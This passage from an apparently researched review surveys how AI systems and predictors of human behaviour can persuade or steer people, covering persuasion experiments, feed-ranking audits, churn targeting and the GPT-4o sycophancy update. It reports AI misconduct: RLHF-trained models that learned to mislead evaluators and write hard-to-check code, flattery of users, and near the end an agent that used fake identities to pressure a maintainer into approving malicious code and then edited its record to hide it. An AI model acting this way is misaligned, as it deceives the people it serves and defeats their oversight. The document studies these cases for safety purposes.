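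Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't detect the alterations, but they didn't ask participants whether anything looked wrong. Instead, participants rated the explanations for qualities such as usefulness, transparency and how well they matched their own reasoning. Ratings of the altered and standard explanations mostly didn't differ significantly. The main exception was in the toxicity task, where people who saw altered explanations trusted the AI less than people who saw standard LIME explanations.

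Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with. The altered scores also agreed with the AI's recommendations about as closely as LIME's did, so checking that the explanation supported the advice would have done little to reveal the alterations. The similar ratings are fairly good evidence that a normal user wouldn't complain, but they only weakly support the claim that people couldn't learn to spot the alterations.

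### Auditing the people instead of the program

If users don't complain, an auditor could look for signs of steering in their choices. George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Attractor Inversion* (ICML 2026). They replace the learner model with a network of four internal units, which is small enough to map its behaviour in full.

The map shows the network's attractors, which are the points where its preference settles if the same event keeps recurring, such as picking one option and winning nothing. George and colleagues argue that an adversary steers people by changing the attractors that govern their choices, rather than one trial at a time. In the two-option task, the attractor for one option without rewards moved from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds, which takes the preference from about 44 per cent to 75 per cent. In the go/no-go task, the attractor for holding back also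 changed sign, and the one for pressing split into several unstable points.

These shifts are in the resting points of a fitted network, and a large shift needn't mean a large change in what people do. A resting point is where the network settles if one event repeats forever, which never happens in a task, and the go/no-go adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues added only about two errors per person. The resting points could also move because people facing an adversary experience different sequences of events, even if they learn in the same way. That would matter for explaining how steering works, but an auditor might still use the shift as a warning sign.

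The audit fits the small network to a record of each user's choices and rewards, then finds the attractor for one option without rewards. It flags the user if the attractor has moved outside the range found in people who aren't being steered. An outsider could use this method to detect steering without seeing inside the system that sets the rewards or deciding what a network's internal calculations are for. But it needs a reliable record of normal behaviour, and people's choices also change for reasons unrelated to an adversary.

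George and colleagues report that a person's attractor before any steering predicts how susceptible they will be, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36 per cent of people resisted, and they tended to start out nearly indifferent. If this holds for new people, an auditor could use the measurement to identify users at risk before anyone tried to steer them, and an adversary with the same records could use it to choose targets.

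### From reward games to written proposals

The reward games differ greatly from the funder's panel. The adversary in the two-square task has four options before each pick, since each square either carries a reward or doesn't. The trustee has five possible repayments. These moves can form an enormous number of long sequences, but none contains an argument, a false claim or a flattering remark. The games show that it is possible to search for rewards that steer people's choices, but they provide little evidence about how people react to text.

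Li and Yin's experiment is closer, since two of its tasks show the altered scores with real pieces of text, but the search could change only the scores. CSIRO, the Australian science agency whose researchers led the 2020 adversary study, quoted Dezfouli as calling that research "theoretical" but its implications potentially "quite staggering" (CSIRO, 2021).

Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to language, using a model of brain responses to find sentences that raise or suppress those responses. Sentences are much richer inputs than coloured squares or feature scores. But a brain response isn't a belief or a decision, so a sentence that produces a strong response may not change what a reader approves.

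The predictors also learned from people doing almost exactly the task in which the researchers later steered choices. The predictor behind the two-square adversary learned from about 48,000 choices by 484 people, which is nearly a century of decisions for a panel that judges 500 proposals a year. Li and Yin needed only about 600 to 1,200 decisions per task, though for the text tasks they used a language model already trained to represent sentences. The funder's few thousand decisions may therefore be enough to begin steering a panel, but a predictor fitted to one panel might not work on another that judges by different standards.

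Participants also had little at stake, with one cent for each reward or a $1 bonus for accurate decisions. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that a controlled game may not reflect real decisions, and they contrast their large effect with that of nudges outside the laboratory. They cite an analysis of published nudge experiments that found a negligible average effect of 0.04 in standardised units after correcting for the tendency to publish successes. The effect for RaCaS was 1.16. Control over the setting probably explains some of the difference, because RaCaS set every result people saw, while a health agency that rearranges a canteen competes with everything else that affects what people eat.

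A writer who submits proposals has much less control than RaCaS did. The panel can read other proposals, look up the applicant's earlier work and discuss the draft before voting. A program that also chose and summarised the studies the panel read would have more control, closer to that of an adversary deciding which rewards a player discovers.

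## Experiments on persuasion by language models

A language model can adapt its argument to a listener's last reply, so it has far more ways to influence people than a program that decides which square will give a reward. It has also learned a great deal about people from its training text. If predicting people and steering them are the same ability, models that are better at working out what a listener thinks should also be better at persuasion, and a model that can't work this out should fail to persuade.

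### A game of asking and telling

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. In the standard test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box, and the subject must say where Sally will look. Language models often pass such tests, but a subject can pass just by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper et al., 2025) tests a more demanding ability, planning theory of mind, which means using a causal understanding of someone's beliefs and desires to choose actions that will change what they do. This ability combines a planner with an interventional forecast of one particular person.

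In MindGames, a game designed by Moore and colleagues, a persuader chats with a target who has to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of AI development and public trust in AI, so there are nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows five. The facts are arranged so that the target initially prefers, for example, proposal C, but would prefer B if they knew everything. The target chooses A, the persuader's favourite, only if they learn two particular facts and don't learn the two that favour B.

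If the target dislikes fast development and likes public trust, the persuader can win by revealing that A slows development and C speeds it up. But if the persuader also reveals that B slows development and raises trust, the target will choose B.

The target in this study was a program that always chose the best proposal for its assigned values, given what it had heard. It answered questions about what it knew and liked but volunteered nothing. The persuader couldn't lie, and rhetoric had no effect. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

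(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

Here (7/9)ⁿ is the chance of avoiding both facts that favour B, and the bracket is the chance that the remaining facts include both useful ones. The product peaks at 7.5 per cent, when n is 6. Moore and colleagues used 10 per cent as a generous estimate of chance.

When Moore and colleagues hid the target's knowledge and values from the persuader, 124 people won 29 per cent of about 200 games. That was 11 percentage points more than o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that reasons at length before answering. The model's result was not significantly better than chance. When the persuader could see the target's knowledge and values, o1-preview won 78 per cent of games and people won 22 per cent.

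o1-preview failed mainly because it seldom asked the target everything it needed to know. It revealed 2.3 facts on average in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people, and if it revealed too much, the target settled on B for the rest of the game. Suggesting that it ask questions didn't help. But it won 60 per cent of the hidden games after seeing an example of a successful one, and 80 per cent when the format made it choose between asking and revealing on each turn. Moore and colleagues played only 20 games of each variant. Even so, gains this large suggest that o1-preview could plan around a target's preferences once something prompted it to find out what they were.

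### When the targets are people

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a more capable OpenAI model from April 2025, and then replaced the program with human targets. In one experiment, the targets played someone with assigned values and earned a $1 bonus for choosing the best proposal for those values. In another, they followed their own values, which they had described in a survey. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal. The results for human persuaders against the program come from the 2025 study.

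| Target | Persuader | Target's knowledge and values hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

When o3 had to discover the target's preferences, it did no better than chance against the program but far better than chance with human targets, although it averaged only about one question every two games with them.

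With human targets, o3 also did better than the human persuaders in all four comparisons, but its lead was statistically significant only when the persuader could see the target's knowledge and values. The samples are small, and the 94 per cent comes from 18 games. Moore and colleagues also discarded more than half of the games with human targets, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit the values they were supposed to follow.

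Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after each conversation. In the hidden games with assigned values, messages from o3 and from the human persuaders would each have persuaded it only 2 per cent of the time, so both were winning in ways that didn't work on the program. Human targets often volunteered what they wanted to know. When two proposals looked equally good, they might go along with the persuader, while the program kept its first choice. With targets who followed their own values, o3 could also try to change those values. In one conversation, it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

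The targets with assigned values almost never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19 per cent of games they chose better. The experiment is therefore good evidence of persuasion but provides little evidence about manipulation.

Moore and colleagues conclude that a system can persuade people without explicitly modelling what a particular listener knows and wants. This weakens the case for making AI systems safe by leaving out human models, because a developer could remove everything that works out an individual's beliefs and still have a persuasive system. But o3 does have a human model in the broad sense, because it learned from text that people wrote and may have learned which arguments usually work. The experiments don't include a system that has never learned from people, so they can't show how persuasive one would be.

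Information about individuals also helped o3. Its success rate with targets who followed their own values more than doubled when it could see their survey answers, although the difference was no longer statistically significant when Moore and colleagues included more of the discarded games. A predictor that could supply such answers might therefore make a persuader like o3 more effective, even though o3 can persuade people without one. Newer models may be better at asking for the information themselves.

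### Choosing replies by their forecast effect

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the search argument. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults chatted with one of 19 language models, which tried to increase their agreement with a given position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

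Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a person's view would change, given the conversation so far. In later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn, and a program sent the one with the largest predicted change. The table compares the gain from choosing replies this way with the gains from other changes, in points of agreement.

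| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Choosing replies by forecast, open models with basic chat training | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies by forecast, developers' own finished models | 0.63 |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Information about the individual | 0.43 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |

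Choosing replies by their predicted persuasiveness raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Choosing replies with the predictor helped more than training models to imitate successful conversations from the predictor's training data, which made no significant difference.

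The finished models gained less from the search. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such models write more consistent replies, which leaves the predictor less to choose from. This means a smaller spread s in the formula for the expected gain. All the candidate replies also followed the same instructions, which limited their variety. The search might have gained more if it could have chosen between, for example, a personal story and a list of statistics.

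Hackenburg and colleagues put information about each person, including their starting view, their reasons for it, their age and the party they supported, in the model's instructions, in its training data or in the predictor. It never added more than one point. The predictor could already see what the person had said in the conversation, so the result shows only that this information adds little to that. Knowing the target's values made a much bigger difference to o3 in Moore and colleagues' game, but the winning message depended on those values by design. In the political conversations, the same approach of giving plenty of facts seems to have worked on most people.

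The search also led the open models to make about one more checkable claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

This is the best evidence so far that a predictor of people's reactions to text can be used to influence people. It is weaker evidence that a more accurate predictor gives more influence, because Hackenburg and colleagues mainly compared using a predictor with not using one. Among models with the same chat training, larger ones were more persuasive, and they are probably also better at predicting people. But larger models also contain more factual knowledge, which alone could explain their greater persuasiveness.

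### Why AI beats expert persuaders

If language models persuade people by understanding them unusually well, they should beat human experts even when both write at the same speed and length. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several groups of people who had good reason to try hard. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

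| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points of agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Debaters after coaching, with AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but didn't become significantly more persuasive.

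The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half to reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

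The number of claims wasn't assigned at random, so the tie could partly reflect other differences between the groups. But a tie at equal speed and length suggests that the AI could choose and phrase an argument about as well as some of the world's best debaters. It gives no sign that the AI understood its listeners better than the debaters did.

Giving someone 37 facts is rational persuasion only if they can judge the facts. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05). False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether each claim adds to the case or whether people take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If people are responding to the number of arguments, the AI's lead depends partly on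 bypassing their reasoning, even if every claim is true.

The AI was also better than people at changing behaviour. In a separate experiment, people talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3. Most of these effects didn't last. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers invited people in the charity experiment to donate again about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect. This fading would matter to a political campaign, but it would do little to protect a panel of overseers who vote soon after reading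 a proposal.

### Forecasters that could be searched

Some language models now predict human behaviour much more generally than Hackenburg and colleagues' predictor. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, an open language model further trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised cognitive models did, and it could still predict choices when the researchers changed a task's cover story.

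*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. It did just as well on unpublished studies, whose results it couldn't have seen in training. Because the experimenters had assigned messages at random, GPT-4 was predicting the effects of interventions.

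Both teams measured accuracy by comparing forecasts with existing experimental results. These comparisons don't show how much influence someone could gain by using Centaur or GPT-4 to search for new messages and trying the best ones on new people.

A simulated test gives some support for a link between better human models and better persuasion. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, simulated prosecutors who try to convince a court, using cases from the records of London's Old Bailey. Language models played the court and followed different rules for updating their beliefs. One of the rules is

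odds of guilt after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if innocent. If a perfectly rational court (α = β = 1) starts with a 30 per cent belief in guilt and hears testimony with a likelihood ratio of 4, its belief rises to 63 per cent. A court that underreacts to evidence, with β = 0.5, reaches only 46 per cent. If the court convicts above 50 per cent, a prosecutor who assumes that the court is rational may stop presenting evidence too soon and lose.

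Cheng and colleagues found that small models trained to persuade several kinds of simulated people changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than models trained to persuade only rational ones. The gain also appeared when the target was GPT-5-mini. Training on a more realistic range of simulated people therefore produced better persuaders, but every target was a language model, so nobody yet knows whether the advantage would carry over to real people.

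### Convincing evaluators and using manipulative tactics

Developers can also train a model to be more convincing without intending to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The training made people more likely to accept the answers but did not make the answers more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% in the reading task and 18.3% in the programming task. The models learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were hard to check.

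Nobody told these models to mislead anyone. The experiment is two years old and its evaluators had little time, so its results are weak evidence about current models or careful reviewers. But it shows that training a model for approval can lead it to find weaknesses in real judges as well as simulated ones.

A model with the goal of influencing someone may not need special tactics to do it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss a purchase or an emotional problem with an AI assistant. Some of the assistants had a hidden goal of steering people toward a harmful option, and some of those also had a list of psychological tactics. In the purchase task, about 60 per cent of people moved toward the harmful option with a manipulative assistant, compared with 36 per cent with a neutral one. In the emotional task, the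 figures were about 42 and 13 per cent. The list of tactics made no noticeable difference in either task.

Akbulut and colleagues found something similar in a much larger study. Gemini 3 Pro talked to people in the UK, the US and India about public policy, investments or food supplements, and tried to win them over to one option without revealing this goal. For some participants, the researchers also instructed it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. For others, they instructed it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A third group read a set of one-sided cards instead.

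Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to count the cues in the policy conversations. Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of its replies when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it wasn't. But the two versions didn't differ significantly on any of the four measures of success: strengthening a person's view, reversing it, getting them to sign a petition and getting them to give money. Both versions did better than the cards on every measure except giving money.

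In the other two subjects, the version with manipulative instructions strengthened more people's views about investments and reversed more people's views about supplements than the version without them. Akbulut and colleagues report no other clear advantage for manipulative instructions in the twelve comparisons across the three subjects.

Individual cues didn't have consistent effects either. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations. Gemini may, for example, have used fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. The researchers also didn't adjust for the number of comparisons. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a predictor trained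 on British listeners might predict Indian listeners' responses poorly.

The policy results are partly good news for developers, because leaving out the manipulative instructions cut the share of replies with these cues by about 70 per cent without making Gemini measurably less persuasive. But the count covered only eight kinds of cue, and both versions of Gemini argued for one side while hiding their goal. A persuader could win Moore and colleagues' game by revealing two true facts and withholding two others, without using any of the eight cues.

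## Evidence from recommendation systems, marketing and chatbots in use

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told language models to change people's minds. Companies that predict human behaviour usually want something more ordinary, such as to keep people on a website or stop them from cancelling a subscription. Some of their products use predictions to choose what each person sees. Outsiders can see what such a product shows but rarely how it chooses, and they seldom learn how the same people would have behaved without it.

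### How a ranked feed works

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter, now X, chose which posts to show each user in April 2023. For every post, the company's program forecast whether the user would engage with it in each of ten ways, such as reposting it, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Ranking programs like this typically multiply each forecast by a weight the company has chosen, add up the results and show the posts with the highest totals first.

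Suppose a like has a weight of 1, and the company is deciding how much a reply should count:

| Post | Forecast chance of a like | Forecast chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 12% | 0.5% | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| Insult aimed at a rival party | 4% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.34 |

The photo comes first with the lower weight and the insult with the higher one, although the forecasts are identical.

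Ranking a feed by predicted engagement is a search against a predictor, limited to posts that already exist. A feed can only show an insult that somebody has posted, whereas someone with a language model could generate a thousand insults and keep the one predicted to get the most replies. This limit matters less as users learn which posts spread and write more like them. Milli and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, the long-term effects of ranking may be larger than the immediate ones.

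The order of the posts doesn't reveal what the predictor has learned about people. The insult might come first because the predictor has learned what provokes people, or only because it has learned that this author's posts usually get replies. Testing the same insult from an unknown author, or a recipe from the usual author, would help distinguish these explanations, but someone who can only watch the feed can't run those tests. So even clear evidence that a feed provokes people wouldn't show whether the system had learned about human weaknesses or only a correlation. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to write new posts, because knowing which author gets replies is little help in writing something provocative.

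### Field trials of ranked feeds

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 to measure the effect of ranking. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts that the ranked feed would have shown and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the posts, shown in random order. The table gives the difference between the ranked and latest posts, in standard deviations.

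| Measure | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see similar posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wish to see similar posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Readers of the ranked posts felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since a platform has a reason to make its visitors want to return.

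Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so ranking increased use while selecting political posts that people said they wanted less. This is the audit's best evidence that ranking can bypass people's judgment, but it doesn't prove manipulation. Someone who replies to an infuriating post may think it deserves an answer, even if they would rather not see more like it.

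Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the same posts by what users said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated wishes might therefore show users fewer posts that provoke them and more that they agree with. However, the researchers had only about twenty posts per user to choose from.

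The audit recorded how people felt just after reading each post, so it can't show whether ranking has a lasting effect on them. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, using Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. They moved a sample of consenting users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But their hostility toward the other party didn't change significantly over a period of up to three months.

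*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) cites another finding from the same election, that changing how much people saw from sources on their own political side also had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

The Meta trial shows that ranking strongly affects how much people use a platform. That is close to the outcome the predictor forecasts and the company seeks. Engagement scores don't reward changes in political views, so any such change would be a side effect. The trial also altered several things at once, and the effects of seeing less incivility and more untrustworthy content could have offset each other.

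Another possible reason for the null result is that the trial's participants had already used ranked feeds, and switching the ranking off might not undo its earlier effects. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues ran an independent experiment with 4,965 active X users in the US in 2023. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions in a conservative direction, and the effects persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. PsyPost's *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right* reports that the researchers suspected a first exposure has a lasting effect on behaviour. Milli and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them and then see posts from those accounts in their chronological feed too.

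Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower change without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 US users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes and flagged those with at least four. After a three-day baseline, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some users and added flagged posts for others for a week. Each group had its own comparison group with unaltered feeds.

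| Difference from the comparison group | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to flagged posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed (0–100) | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

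Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth after the experiment to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the US parties. But those estimates are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first estimate runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be tiny. The final survey, taken the day after the experiment, found no significant difference in emotions and was too early to show whether the change in warmth lasted.

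The experiment is good evidence that reordering posts can change how people feel, but the extension only classified text and didn't forecast anyone's reactions. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no impact on their experience, and others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. Asking users would therefore be a poor way to detect this kind of steering, even when they know they are in an experiment.

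Neither change significantly affected how often people visited, how long they stayed, or how often they liked or reposted posts. Flagged posts also attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones. A company that ranked posts for engagement would therefore have had little reason to favour hostility itself. But political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, and about a third of the political posts in these feeds were flagged. A ranking program could therefore spread hostility simply by promoting political posts, even if its predictor had learned nothing about the appeal of hostility.

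### Predicting which customers will leave

A platform can keep testing its feed on its users, but many other companies predict behaviour from past records and then choose whom to influence. A phone company, for example, may forecast which customers are about to cancel and send an offer to those at highest risk. Ascarza (2018) found in *Retention Futility* that these customers are not necessarily the best ones to target.

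Suppose the company has 1,000 high-risk customers, of whom 600 will leave without an offer and 620 with one. It also has 1,000 low-risk customers, of whom 200 will leave without an offer and 80 with one. If it sends no offers, it will lose 800 customers. If it can afford 1,000 offers and sends them all to the high-risk group, it will lose 820. If it sends them to the low-risk group, it will lose 680. The risk forecasts are right about who will leave, but using them to choose who gets an offer is worse than sending none. The company needs to know each customer's lift, which is how much the offer reduces that customer's chance of leaving.

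Ascarza used data from two field experiments. In one, a membership organisation in North America added a gift to some members' renewal messages. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Because each experiment compared people who did and didn't get the offer, Ascarza could estimate which kinds of customer it influenced. The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”* reports that targeting customers by their sensitivity to the offer reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than targeting them by their risk of leaving. Sometimes, targeting those most likely to leave increased the number who left.

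Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, explains that the comparison between the two targeting rules came from simulations based on the field data. The companies didn't run two rival campaigns, so the size of the advantage depends partly on the model. But an earlier field experiment showed that a well-meant attempt to keep customers can cause more of them to leave. In *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, 10 per cent of customers whose provider encouraged them to switch to a cheaper plan left within three months, compared with 6 per cent of those who got no recommendation.

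Like the campaign's records, the risk forecasts don't show how an offer would change what customers do, but a company can easily find this out for a single offer. It sends the offer to a random sample of customers, records who stays with and without it, and fits a second model to the difference. This model is made for steering customers, but the steering need not be manipulative. A gift or extra credit gives them an ordinary reason to stay, which they can weigh for themselves.

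### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

A chatbot can produce almost any text, whereas a phone company chooses among a few offers, so training a chatbot on users' reactions offers many more ways to find something they like. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

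OpenAI had trained the model with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't say how it turned those ratings into rewards. But no user had rated the new answers that the model wrote during training, so the signal presumably came from a program that had learned to predict ratings. If so, training adjusted the model to write answers that the program predicted users would approve of.

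OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Simulated ratings had a similar effect on Williams and colleagues' chatbot. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also included changes related to memory and newer data, and the company doesn't report training a version without the ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared.

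OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. A small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reactions.

The training and the trial both relied on users' approval, so the trial was not an independent audit of the training. Kumar and Garrabrant had warned about this loss. The expert testers provided a more independent check because they judged the model against the behaviour OpenAI wanted. OpenAI later said it should have given them more attention.

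The trial compared people who had the update with people who didn't, so OpenAI could have followed both groups to see whether flattery changed what they believed or did. But the measures it describes are ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. User reports have no comparison group, so they show what the model wrote but not how much it influenced people. Someone who quits a job after a chatbot praises the idea, for example, might have quit anyway.

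OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help if people come to regret the flattery and their later ratings reflect that. But a longer-term measure also rewards a system for making people easier to satisfy, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulations.

### An agent that invented supporters

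Training could have produced GPT-4o's flattery without any planning by the model. An AI agent's behavior in July 2026 looks much more deliberate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, and had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. The agent created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

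The maintainer had the same role as the funder's panel, since the code needed human approval. The agent's method counts as manipulation because the invented supporters made one agent's view look like several independent ones. Support from several people is evidence only if they have judged the code separately.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or specifically told them not to. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence on a hard task. A faulty prompt had led some agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents also took unauthorised actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI says it can't estimate how likely such behaviour is outside these unusual conditions.

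Investigators have better evidence about intent here than with a feed, because they could read records of each step the agent took. The agent researched the project's maintainers before approaching them. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. This looks like planning, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues use to identify intent. But AISI couldn't determine when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed everything was part of a fictional test. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic later called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

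The agent's actions don't show whether it predicted how this particular maintainer would react to a second supporter or repeated a tactic described in its training text.

The pressure did affect someone else, a student who had warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. Two of the agent's accounts argued with him. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he told Reuters their replies made him begin to doubt his conclusion. He then confirmed that he had been right by running the code in an isolated environment, a test whose result didn't depend on how many people seemed to disagree with him.
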